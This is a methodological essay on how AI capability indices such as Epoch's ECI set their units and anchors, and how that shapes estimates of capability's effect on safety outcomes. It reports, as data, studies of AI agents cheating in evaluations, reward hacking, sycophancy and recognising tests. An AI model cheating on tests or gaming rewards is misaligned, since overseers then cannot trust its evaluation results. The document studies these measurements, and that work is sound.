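$$10 \times \frac{\lambda_A^2}{\lambda_A^2 + w}$$

With $w = 4$, the prediction depends heavily on the restriction:

| Restriction | Loading of A | Predicted score above average |
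|---|---|---|
| Variance of capability at 1 | 20 | 9.9 points |
| Loading of C at 1 | 4 | 8 points |
| Loading of B at 1 | 2 | 5 points |
| Loading of A at 1 | 1 | 2 points |

Without a penalty, the prediction would be 10 in every row. Klopp and Klößner prove that the scaling method doesn't affect the fit when the fitting criterion depends only on the observed and predicted covariances. A penalty on the parameters makes the criterion depend directly on their values as well, so a likelihood-ratio test based on penalised fits can give different results under different restrictions.

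The penalty can even reverse the order of two models, because it shrinks estimates most for models with the fewest scores. Suppose a second model is 6 points above average on each of four benchmarks that all have the same loading as A. With capability in SDs, the penalised estimates are 9.9 points above average for the first model and 6.0 for the second, in units of A. With A as the marker, they are 2 and 3 points above average. If the first model complies with fewer harmful requests, comparing the two suggests that capability reduces harmful compliance with capability in SDs, but increases it with A as the marker.

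Bayesian priors have the same weakness, since a squared penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. A prior with an SD of 1 is sensible if capability has an SD of 1. With A as the marker, capability has an SD of 20, so a model 2 SDs above average is 40 prior SDs from the centre and has practically no probability under the prior. The zero point also matters, because on an index with an average of 130 and an SD of 10, a prior centred on 0 pulls every model's estimate towards a capability 13 SDs below average. Changing the unit affects a prior that favours slopes near a particular value, but not one that only requires slopes to be positive.

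If the penalty covers the loadings as well, it has a preferred unit of its own. Suppose 20 models have capabilities with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that their squares add up to 20. The squared loadings of A, B and C add up to 525. On an index with $k$ units per SD, the total penalty before weighting is

$$20k^2 + \frac{525}{k^2}$$

This is smallest, about 205, when $k$ is about 2.3. It is 545 with the variance fixed at 1, and about 8,000 with A as the marker. The penalised criterion already determines the size of the unit, so fixing A's loading at 1 adds a real restriction, much as it does with the CES function. (The direction remains undetermined, because squares ignore signs.)

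An analyst can avoid these problems by always fitting the penalised model on the same scale, for example with the variance of capability set to 1, and then converting the results to the published scale. The choice of anchors then affects only the units and the zero point. Fitting on another scale also works if the analyst adjusts the penalty to match. With A as the marker, $w$ must fall from 4 to 4/400 = 0.01, which brings the predicted score back to 9.9 points above average.

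## How AI capability indices fix their scale

AI researchers combine the restrictions described so far in different ways, and impose them either while fitting the index or by converting the results afterwards. The timing matters if the fit includes a penalty or a prior, since its strength depends on the index's unit.

### The Rosetta Stone index

Ho and colleagues estimate a capability for each of 179 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. That makes 255 unknowns, or 253 after they fix two to set the scale. They exclude models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and their 1,324 scores cover about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. The software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the squared prediction errors plus a squared (L2) penalty of strength 0.1.

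The paper fixes the scale by setting WinoGrande's slope to 1 and its difficulty to 0. All 17 notable models it lists are well above zero. The weakest, Claude 2.0, has a capability of 1.40 and an expected WinoGrande score of 80%, while the strongest, GPT-5, has a capability of 2.65 and an expected score of 93%. WinoGrande therefore does little to distinguish these models, even though it defines the scale's unit.

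Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a capability of 2.6 means little by itself, and they suggest two ways to interpret it. One is to count in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" of 1.05 units each. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and o1-mini has 2.16, so o1-mini is about half a jump better. This method in effect uses GPT-4 and GPT-5 as anchor models, and its result doesn't depend on which benchmark sets the scale.

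The other is to convert capability into a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Their fitted formula is

$$\text{time horizon} = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$$

Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 multiplies the time horizon by $\exp(3.69 \times 1.05)$, or about 48. Using a different scale would change the values 3.69 and 4.58 but would not change the factor of 48.

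### Changing the anchor benchmark

Suppose another benchmark has a slope of 3 and a difficulty of 2 on the WinoGrande scale. Making it the anchor changes every capability to

$$C' = 3(C - 2)$$

GPT-5 moves from 2.65 to 1.95, and Claude 2.0 moves from 1.40 to -1.80. The reverse formula, $C = 2 + C'/3$, recovers the original values. Without a penalty, every anchor should therefore give the same capabilities after a linear alignment like this one, apart from tiny numerical errors.

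Ho and colleagues repeated their fit with other benchmarks as the anchor and found that the estimates changed very little. They show the changes as error bars around the original estimates, but call the bars standard deviations in the text and ranges in the caption. They must have put the results on a common scale first, because setting a hard benchmark's difficulty to 0 would otherwise have substantially lowered every model's estimated capability.

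The error bars are small but not zero, so either the alignment was incomplete or the fits themselves differed. The penalty could make the fits differ. The paper doesn't specify which parameters the penalty covers, but if it covers capabilities, its size depends on the anchor's slope. In the example above, the new anchor triples the distances between models and so multiplies the penalty on those distances by nine. This happens only if the anchor's slope is held at 1 during the fit. If Ho and colleagues had rescaled the results afterwards instead, the choice of anchor could not have affected the fit.

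The difficulty restriction doesn't have this problem. Ho and colleagues estimate the capabilities and difficulties first and then shift them all so that WinoGrande's difficulty is 0.

The anchor matters more in another analysis by Ho and colleagues, which tests whether models look more capable on benchmarks that AI developers optimise for. They counted a benchmark as optimised for if at least one major developer had reported a score on it. They fitted the index separately to a set of these benchmarks and a set of others, with the same anchor in both. The anchor is the only benchmark the two fits share, so any peculiarity in how it relates to the rest of either set can shift or stretch all the capability estimates from that fit.

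They therefore repeated the comparison with about 20 different anchors. Capabilities were on average 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for benchmarks, and the p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on the anchor. None of these results is significant, but the variation in p-values shows that the choice of anchor affects more than the units in this comparison.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

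The ECI now uses a different method of estimation and a different scale from those in the Rosetta Stone paper. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current fit covers 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports scores for 264 models. Epoch AI fits the index by Bayesian methods on what it calls a raw scale, with two restrictions:

$$\sum_b d_b = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \prod_b a_b = 1$$

One constraint sets the index's zero point at the average difficulty of the benchmarks, and another sets its unit by making the geometric mean of the slopes 1. The slopes have a lognormal prior, which allows only positive values, so higher capability always means higher expected scores.

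Fixing the geometric mean of the slopes is similar to fixing the average loading. In the logistic version of the running example, A, B and C have slopes of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 per SD of capability, so their geometric mean is 0.4. Fixing that mean at 1 makes one raw unit equal to 2.5 SDs. The effect of capability on harmful compliance, which is -6 per SD, is then -6/0.4 = -15 per raw unit.

Epoch AI's priors make sense only on the raw scale. Capabilities and difficulties have flat priors between -50 and 50, which would rule out GPT-5's published value of 150. The prior for slopes has a median of 1, but on the published scale the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI are 0.08 and 0.21. Epoch AI fits the model on the raw scale and converts the results afterwards, so the published units don't affect the priors.

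The conversion uses two anchor models. In every posterior draw, Epoch AI applies the linear formula that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

$$\mathrm{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

The raw scale's unit and zero point cancel out of this formula, so if a new benchmark with an unusually steep slope changes the raw unit, that change alone does not affect ECI values. The values can still change, because the new scores may alter the estimated distances between models.

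The anchors keep their names from one version to the next, but their definitions can change. In an early set of ECI scores from Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 150.00 at its medium reasoning setting and 149.63 at its high setting. A later Epoch AI table labels the anchor "GPT-5 (high)". The current index combines each model's settings by taking its highest score on each benchmark, so the GPT-5 at 150 now represents the model's best results across settings. Analysts who combine data from different versions are therefore using slightly different anchors, although using the high setting as the anchor in the early fit would have changed the unit by only about 2%.

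### Why the anchor models have no uncertainty

Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals for every model except the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The fraction in the formula is 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1 for GPT-5 in every draw, so their scores are always 130 and 150. Both models' capabilities are still uncertain on the raw scale, and the conversion transfers that uncertainty to the other models, much as fixing a loading transfers its uncertainty to other parameters.

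For models beyond 150, the transferred uncertainty grows with distance. Suppose the estimated gap between the anchors is 5% too large, and consider a model whose true ECI is 162.5. The effect depends on which anchor's estimate is wrong:

- If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimate is too low, the model's distance from GPT-5 is still right, but 12.5 points become 12.5/1.05 = 11.9. Its ECI is 161.9, which is 0.6 points too low.
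- If GPT-5's estimate is too high, the model's distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still right, but 32.5 points become 32.5/1.05 = 31.0. Its ECI is 161.0, which is 1.5 points too low.

For a model at 180, the same errors would be 1.4 and 2.4 points. Uncertainty about the gap will therefore matter more as new models score further above GPT-5.

Epoch AI's table of scores for models released up to the summer of 2026 shows the intervals widening above 150:

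| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 95.96 | 85.58 to 103.37 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.80 | 124.17 to 130.67 | 6.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | none | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.63 | 148.55 to 150.84 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | none | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.31 | 151.68 to 155.05 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.67 | 156.41 to 161.45 | 5.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 159.33 to 165.76 | 6.4 |

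The width of a model's interval also depends on how many scores the model has and how well they agree. The gap between the anchors can't fully explain the width, because GPT-4o is only 1.2 points from an anchor but its interval is as wide as Claude Fable 5's.

An error in the gap also shifts all the frontier models' scores in the same direction. If the gap is too large, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro (161.71) both get scores that are too low, but the 0.77-point difference between them changes by only about 0.04. The published intervals don't show this shared error because each describes one model separately. Treating the intervals as independent errors would misrepresent how well the data determine the difference between two frontier models.

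The wide gap between the anchors also keeps the index from reversing direction. If Epoch AI had used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 as its anchors, GPT-5.1 would have scored higher than GPT-5 in some draws and lower in others. The conversion would then have reversed the index in one of these two sets of draws, even though every slope on the raw scale is positive.

### Which Claude 3.5 Sonnet?

Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and an upgraded one in October 2024. The ECI anchor is the June release. In the early Epoch AI data, the version dated 20 June scores exactly 130.00 and the October version scores 133.59.

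The capabilities in Ho and colleagues' paper illustrate how much this matters. They are 1.81 for the June release, 1.97 for the October release and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting. Putting 20 index points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 makes one unit on the paper's scale equal to

$$\frac{20}{2.65 - 1.81} = 23.8 \text{ points} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{20}{2.65 - 1.97} = 29.4 \text{ points}$$

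If harmful compliance falls by 12 percentage points per unit on the paper's scale, it falls by about 0.50 percentage points per index point with the June release as the anchor and by about 0.41 with the October release. These figures are only illustrative because they apply the ECI's anchor values to capabilities from a different fit.

The ECI's own scores allow the same comparison within one fit. The October release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134.29, which is 15.71 points below GPT-5's 150. If that release were the anchor at 130, the gap would be 20 points, and each current point would equal about 1.27 new points. An effect of -0.50 per point would shrink to -0.39, and Claude Fable 5 would move from 162.5 to about 165.9. If a paper says only that "Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130", readers can't tell which of the two scales it used, because it doesn't specify the release.

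In its FAQ, Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and says it may revisit the two calibration points. It also warns that a model's score can change as new data come in, even if nobody retests the model. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 144.25 at its high setting in the early data and 147.06 in the more recent table. Both tables put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so o3 moved from 71% to 85% of the way between them. No linear formula that keeps these two anchors fixed can convert one o3 score into the other. The change may be partly due to Epoch AI's practice of combining a model's settings, and partly to new benchmarks and scores.

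A study that uses the ECI should therefore report the date of its data as well as the anchors.

### Other ways to set the scale

An analyst who uses the first principal component instead of a latent variable also has to fix a scale. Doubling every weight in the component would quadruple its variance, so the weights have to be limited, usually by requiring their squares to add up to 1. The zero point is normally the average model.

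Under this restriction, the unit depends on the number of benchmarks. If all the scores are standardised, the variance of the first component is the number of benchmarks times the share of total variance it explains. With 12 benchmarks and the 79.4% share from Zhu's leaderboard data, the variance is 9.5 and the SD is 3.1, so an effect of -6 per SD becomes -1.9 per unit. With 38 benchmarks and the same share, the SD is 5.5 and the effect is -1.1 per unit. Some programs avoid this by rescaling the component to a variance of 1. Standard principal component analysis also needs a complete table of scores, which is a serious limitation for data like Ho and colleagues', where four-fifths of the table is empty.

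A plain average of benchmark scores needs no restriction, because it keeps the benchmarks' own units. In the running example, the expected average rises by 11.67 points per SD of capability. If we ignore errors in the scores, the effect is therefore -0.51 per point, the same as with the average-loading restriction. But the scale changes whenever the list of benchmarks changes. Replacing C with a test that has the same loading but on which every model scores 30 points higher would raise all the averages by 10 points.

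This kind of instability affects published indices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies how quickly AI models lose their share of revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. Zhang, Zhang and Xu had access to the composite index of Artificial Analysis, which runs models through a common set of tests, but that index is rescaled whenever its benchmarks are revised. They therefore mainly use a one-factor model that they fitted themselves. Its scale combines an anchor model with a fixed variance. Zero is the capability of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and one unit is one SD of capability across models with a price.

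Zhu's study of AI prices fixes the slopes and difficulties of ten benchmarks, not just those of GPQA Diamond. Zhu first fits the ten benchmarks, which link older and newer models, then holds their slopes and difficulties at the estimated values while fitting everything else. This fixes 20 numbers, although two are enough to set the scale. Fixing the other 18 prevents newer benchmarks with few scores from altering the estimates for the ten links. It can also change the relative distances between models, so it isn't merely a choice of units. Zhu notes that any defects in the ten benchmarks carry over to the rest of the scale.

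The scales compare as follows:

| Index | Zero point | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Difficulty of WinoGrande | Makes WinoGrande's slope 1 |
| ECI, raw scale | Average difficulty of the benchmarks | Makes the geometric mean of the slopes 1 |
| ECI, published scale | 130 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1/20 of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 |
| Zhu | Difficulty of GPQA Diamond | Makes GPQA Diamond's slope 1 |
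| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o (May 2024) | One SD across priced models |
| First principal component | Average model | Makes the squared weights add up to 1 |
| Plain average | Zero on every benchmark | One point of average score |

The main results of both economics papers don't depend on these units. Zhang and colleagues predict how fast a model loses revenue share by multiplying the sensitivity of demand to capability by the growth in rivals' capability. If the unit of capability doubles, the sensitivity doubles and the growth halves, so the prediction stays the same.

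Zhu estimates how fast prices have fallen for a given level of capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 SDs. The typical estimate is that log price rises by 0.56 per SD of capability. Multiplying the two gives 0.82, or about 0.55 a year. (Zhu reports 0.58 because the calculation uses a separate price estimate for each period.) The result doesn't depend on the unit used to measure capability, but Zhu points out that this is true only if the scale stays the same over time. If the unit or zero point drifted from month to month, the drift would look like a change in price.

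### Compute efficiency in any unit

Ho and colleagues use their index to estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. They assume that

$$C_m = h \ln F_m + b_m$$

where $F_m$ is the amount of computation used to train model $m$ and $h$ is the gain in capability per unit of log compute. The remaining term, $b_m$, measures the quality of the algorithms and data.

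The calculation has three steps. Ho and colleagues first estimate $h$ within families of models that share the same training recipe, so that differences in algorithms don't distort it. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models each, give an average of 0.168. They then subtract $h \ln F_m$ from each model's capability to get $b_m$, and find that it rises by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. Finally, they ask how much less compute would produce the same capability. If $b$ rises by 0.297, $\ln F$ can fall by 0.297/0.168, so the compute requirement falls each year by a factor of

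$$\exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 6$$

Both numbers in the fraction are in units of capability, so the units cancel. The conversions from the Claude 3.5 Sonnet example confirm this:

| Scale | Capability per unit of log compute, $h$ | Annual rise in $b$ | Annual gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande's slope at 1 | 0.168 | 0.297 | 5.9 times |
| 20 points between the June release and GPT-5 | 4.00 | 7.07 | 5.9 times |
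| 20 points between the October release and GPT-5 | 4.94 | 8.74 | 5.9 times |

Moving the zero point doesn't matter either, because it shifts every $b_m$ equally and so doesn't change the annual rise. But both numbers must come from the same scale. Dividing 7.07 index points by 0.168, which is on a different scale, would imply that compute efficiency improves by a factor of about $10^{18}$ a year.

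Ho and colleagues also report that improvements in algorithms alone, with training compute held constant, raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. That number does depend on the scale, and is equivalent to about 7 index points a year if the June release is the anchor and about 9 if the October release is.

The sixfold estimate is imprecise. The LLaMA 2 family gives an $h$ of 0.20 and a fourfold annual efficiency gain, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. With statistical uncertainty included, estimates from the three families range from no gain to a 50-fold gain. Using every model with a compute estimate, instead of comparing models within families, gives a 2.7-fold gain. A regression that estimates the effects of compute and release date together gives a gain of about 20-fold. None of these estimates depends on the index's unit or zero point, so changing either would not bring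 them closer together.

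## Estimating the effect of capability on a safety outcome

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines whether AI safety tests mostly measure general capability. If they do, a developer can train a larger model, score higher on the tests, and present the gain as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

To build a capability index, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including WinoGrande and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They standardised each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then took the first principal component, which accounts for 70.8% of the variance. A model's capability score is its value on this component. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures. These are some of their results:

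| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | -0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | -0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are strongly correlated with general capability. More capable chat models were better at recognising moral norms but more sycophantic. They also had more hazardous knowledge, as measured by WMDP, but this is true almost by construction because hazardous knowledge is a kind of knowledge.

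Changing the component's unit or zero point doesn't change these correlations, because it doesn't change the order of the models, but reversing the component's direction would reverse every sign. The paper also compares two slopes, which do depend on the unit. The slope of TruthfulQA accuracy against capability was 38.2 for chat models and 30.8 for 27 base models, which have had no chat training. Ren and colleagues standardised the benchmarks and extracted the component separately in each group, so one unit may be a larger difference in capability among chat models than among base models. As with the open-weight and closed models earlier, the slopes are comparable only on a common scale.

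### Correlations and the choice of models

A correlation depends on how widely the sampled models vary in capability, but not on the unit used to measure it. Ren and colleagues' chat models span more than four standard deviations, from Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, with a capability score of -7.56, to Mixtral 8x22B, with 4.85. A study of frontier models alone would cover a much narrower range.

With the running example's variances of 36 from capability and 108 from other influences, the correlation in a sample where capability has an SD of $s$ is

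$$r = \frac{-6s}{\sqrt{36s^2 + 108}}$$

Suppose an analyst keeps only frontier models, among which capability has an SD of 0.3:

| | All models | Frontier models only |
|---|---|---|
| SD of capability | 1 | 0.3 |
| Effect per SD of the full set | -6 | -6 |
| Variance due to capability | 36 | 3.24 |
| Variance due to other influences | 108 | 108 |
| Correlation | -0.50 | -0.17 |
| Standard error of the effect with 20 models | 2.3 | 7.7 |
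| Models needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect | about 30 | about 270 |

Because of this range restriction, an analyst who sees only the correlation of -0.17 might conclude that capability stops mattering at the frontier, even though a one-SD difference in capability still goes with a 6-point difference in harmful compliance. The regression coefficient is a better guide because selecting models by capability doesn't bias it, though it becomes much less precise. Selecting models by the outcome does bias the coefficient, so if developers never release models that comply with too many harmful requests, for example, a study of released models will miss part of the relation.

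An analyst who knows both SDs can convert the restricted correlation into the one for the full set:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{r/s}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2/s^2}}$$

With $r = -0.17$ and $s = 0.3$, this gives -0.50 again. The formula requires a linear relation and the same residual variance in both sets. It also magnifies sampling error. With 20 frontier models, the 95% interval for the corrected correlation runs from about -0.92 to +0.72, so the estimate provides almost no information.

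Adding models can change a correlation for reasons that are hard to pin down. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of -0.44 between knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks in 21 models. The correlation was +0.54 among the first six models they added, +0.01 among the next 13, and -0.16 among all 40. The 95% interval for the change includes zero, so chance could explain all of it. The mix of developers doesn't seem to explain it, because subsets with the original mix had a median correlation of -0.17.

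### Studies of cheating, hallucination and sycophancy

Few of the more recent studies report a regression coefficient. Most report a correlation, or a plot and a qualitative conclusion. Their conclusions therefore don't depend on the unit of the index, but these studies also don't estimate the percentage-point difference in cheating or hallucination rates associated with a given difference in capability.

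*AA-Omniscience* (2025) compares factual reliability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten benchmarks. Because the index is a composite of benchmark scores, it needs no identification restriction. The paper concludes that models with high overall intelligence do not reliably have low hallucination rates. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, for example, have strong index scores but hallucinate often. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how inclined AI agents are to take dangerous actions. Its capability index is the LMArena rating, which comes from users' votes between pairs of answers, and safety has a Pearson correlation of only about 0.10 with it. Ren and colleagues had used the same kind of rating as a safety outcome, treating it as a measure of alignment, and found a correlation of +0.62 with capability.

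Cheating shows no clear trend with capability either. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.11 between the Artificial Analysis index and the propensity to cheat, across 16 models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cybersecurity tasks in which models have to find a hidden code without breaking the rules. It reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time and that the rate did not rise with capability, but it doesn't name a capability index or give a correlation coefficient. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI tested five models. With five models, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings are identical or exactly reversed, so AISI's finding is weak evidence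 that no trend exists.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses the ECI to study forecasting errors rather than safety. The models' ECI scores range from 114 to 155. In one comparison, the rank correlation between ECI and forecasting performance was -0.42, so models with higher scores tended to forecast worse. Among models using extended reasoning, the correlation was -0.56. Using different anchor models for the ECI would change the scores but neither correlation.

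Two studies report similar correlations for sycophancy but find opposite relationships. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of -0.67 between capability and scores on a benchmark where higher means *less* sycophantic, so more capable models tended to give in to users more. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a correlation of -0.73 between accuracy and the sycophancy rate, so more accurate models tended to give in less. Rescaling the capability index can't reconcile these results. The studies cover different models and define both sycophancy and capability differently.

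Some capability indices now also include part of the safety outcome. Non-hallucination has a 5% weight in version 5 of the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If that component runs from 0 to 100, a model that hallucinates 40 percentage points less than another gains 2 index points from the component alone, which equals the gap between the second and third models at launch (57 and 55). Suppose hallucination has an SD of 20 points and is unrelated to the rest of the index, which contributes an SD of 8. The correlation between the full index and hallucination is then about -0.12, even though capability in the ordinary sense has no effect on hallucination. An analyst studying hallucination should remove the component from the index before estimating the effect.

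### The scale of the outcome

The coefficient also depends on the scale on which the analyst measures safety. If the outcome is a rate, the obvious scale is percentage points, and the main alternative is log-odds (the logit of the rate).

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security startup launched in December 2026, has suitable data. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates are 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two scales put the gaps between these models in opposite orders:

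| Comparison | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 10.6 | 0.97 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 | 0.49 |

Percentage points are suitable for estimating how many incidents to expect, since a fall in the cheating rate from 60% to 50% prevents more cheating than a fall from 4% to 1%. For proportional changes in rare behaviour, log-odds are more suitable.

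A linear model in percentage points and a logistic model in log-odds make different predictions. In the running example, the average model complies with 30% of harmful requests. For small differences around that average, an effect of -6 percentage points per SD matches a log-odds effect of -0.06/(0.3 × 0.7), or about -0.29. For a model 6 SDs above average, the linear model predicts an impossible -6% compliance rate, while the logistic model predicts about 7%. The choice of scale can also change which of two effects is larger. If a one-SD increase in capability is associated with a fall in compliance from 50% to 40% at one developer and from 4% to 2% at another, the first effect is five times as large in percentage points, but the second is larger in log-odds (-0.71 against -0.41).

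Log-odds are undefined for a model that never misbehaves in the test. Adding a small number to the rate avoids the problem, but then the result depends on that number. Logistic regression on the counts of safe and unsafe runs is better, and it gives more weight to models with more runs.

Random error in the outcome is less of a problem. On a test with 50 prompts, a measured compliance rate of 30% has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Error of this size adds 42 to the variance of harmful compliance and weakens the correlation from -0.50 to -0.44, but the coefficient is still -6 on average.

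A more serious problem is that the scoring rule can make a safety score partly a measure of capability. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks and scores them on the steps they complete, so an agent that tries and fails looks safe. In Wang and colleagues' data, the safest model by this measure is Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest on GPQA. In another test, R-Judge, models decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. The rank correlation with MMLU is +0.71 if the score counts correct decisions on both safe and unsafe records, but +0.16 if it counts only the safe ones. Ren and colleagues found that the choice of measure also matters for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. One standard measure has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy in chat models, and another has 0.20.

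When a safety outcome combines several measures, capability's effects on them can cancel out. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. If a one-SD increase in capability raised one rate by 6 points and lowered the other by 6, an equally weighted average would not change. An analyst should estimate the two effects separately before combining them.

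### Error in the estimated index

Most of these analyses have two steps. The analyst estimates the index, then treats the estimates as exact when relating them to the outcome. But each estimate contains error:

$$\hat C_m = C_m + e_m$$

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe the classical version of this equation, in which the error averages zero and is unrelated to true capability. The reliability of the index is the share of its variance that comes from true capability:

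$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{\mathrm{Var}(C) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If true capability has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, reliability is 0.8. The error adds to the variance of the index without adding to its covariance with harmful compliance, so the estimated effect shrinks, or attenuates, from -6 to -6 × 0.8 = -4.8.

The fixed-variance restriction is ambiguous here because it could apply to true capability or to the capability estimates. The effect of -4.8 is per SD of true capability, but the estimates have an SD of $\sqrt{1.25}$, or 1.118. An analyst who standardises them to an SD of 1 gets an effect of -4.8 × 1.118 = -5.4 per observed SD. To recover -6, the analyst must divide -4.8 by 0.8, or -5.4 by $\sqrt{0.8}$. Dividing -5.4 by 0.8 gives -6.7, which is too large in magnitude.

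Measurement error attenuates the estimated effect much more when the sample covers a narrow range of capability, although a narrow range alone does not bias the coefficient. If errors of the same variance (0.25) affect frontier models, whose true capabilities have a variance of only 0.09, reliability is 0.09/0.34 = 0.26 and the estimated effect is -1.6.

A high correlation between two indices across many models is therefore weak evidence that either index is reliable among frontier models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how far academic evaluations trail the best available models, reports a correlation of 0.934 between ECI and ratings from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) across 53 models. If the two measures had independent errors and were equally reliable, each would have a reliability of about 0.93. In a sample with 0.3 times the spread in true capability, the same errors would lower the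 reliability to 0.56, and a true effect of -6 would be estimated as about -3.4.

Epoch AI's published 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points. If every model in a study had that standard error, reliability would be about 0.85 if the models' scores had an SD of 5 points, and below 0.6 if the SD were 3 points. These figures are approximate because the errors in frontier models' scores are partly shared.

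### Ways to correct for the error

If the analyst knows the reliability, the simplest correction is to divide the estimated effect by it. This also divides the standard error by the reliability, so the z statistic doesn't change. Attenuation makes a real effect look smaller, but it doesn't make a nonexistent effect significant when capability is the only predictor.

Another correction is to shrink the capability estimates towards the average before running the regression. With a reliability of 0.8, a model estimated at 2 SDs above average is moved to 1.6 SDs. Shrinking every estimate this way changes the coefficient from -4.8 to -6. Bayesian software does this automatically when capability has a normal prior. Analysts sometimes undo the correction by accident when they standardise the shrunken estimates to an SD of 1, which returns the coefficient to -5.4.

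An analyst can also take many random draws of each model's capability from its posterior distribution, run the regression on each set of draws, and average the results. This carries the uncertainty into the standard error, but it doesn't remove attenuation if the software made the draws without using the safety outcome, because the random part of each draw is then unrelated to harmful compliance. With a normal prior, the draws have a variance of 1 and the effect is still -4.8. With a flat prior like the ECI's, there is no shrinkage, so each draw adds more error to an estimate that already contains some. The variance rises to 1.5 and the average effect is -6/1.5 = -4, which is more attenuated than if the analyst had ignored the uncertainty.

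| Method | Estimated effect when the true effect is -6 |
|---|---|
| Estimates treated as exact | -4.8 |
| The same estimates standardised to an SD of 1 | -5.4 |
| Effect divided by the reliability | -6 |
| Shrunken estimates | -6 |
| Posterior draws, normal prior, outcome left out | -4.8 |
| Posterior draws, flat prior, outcome left out | -4 |
| Posterior draws that use the outcome | -6 |
| Joint estimation of the index and the effect | -6 |

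All the corrections depend on the classical assumptions about error. Jo and Wilson doubt that these hold for AI, because a model's score shifts systematically with the wording of the questions, the sampling settings and the context. For example, if a developer tests its own models with unusually favourable prompts, all its capability estimates will be too high. Dividing by the reliability can't fix this kind of error.

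Error in a capability index can also create a false effect when the index is a control variable. Suppose two safety measures each have a correlation of 0.6 with capability and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other will be 0.36, and it will disappear after controlling for true capability. Controlling for an index with a reliability of 0.8 instead leaves a partial correlation of 0.10. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that models that are better at recognising tests are less swayed by the framing of harmful requests, with a correlation of -0.79. This becomes -0.77 after controlling for the logarithm of the number of parameters. Model size is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation, but size is a crude measure of capability, so capability could still explain more of the correlation than size does.

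### Joint estimation

Joint estimation fits the benchmark equations and the outcome equation together, so there are no separate capability scores to treat as exact. If the model is right, the estimated effect is -6 in a large sample. The drawback is that the safety outcome becomes one more measurement of capability.

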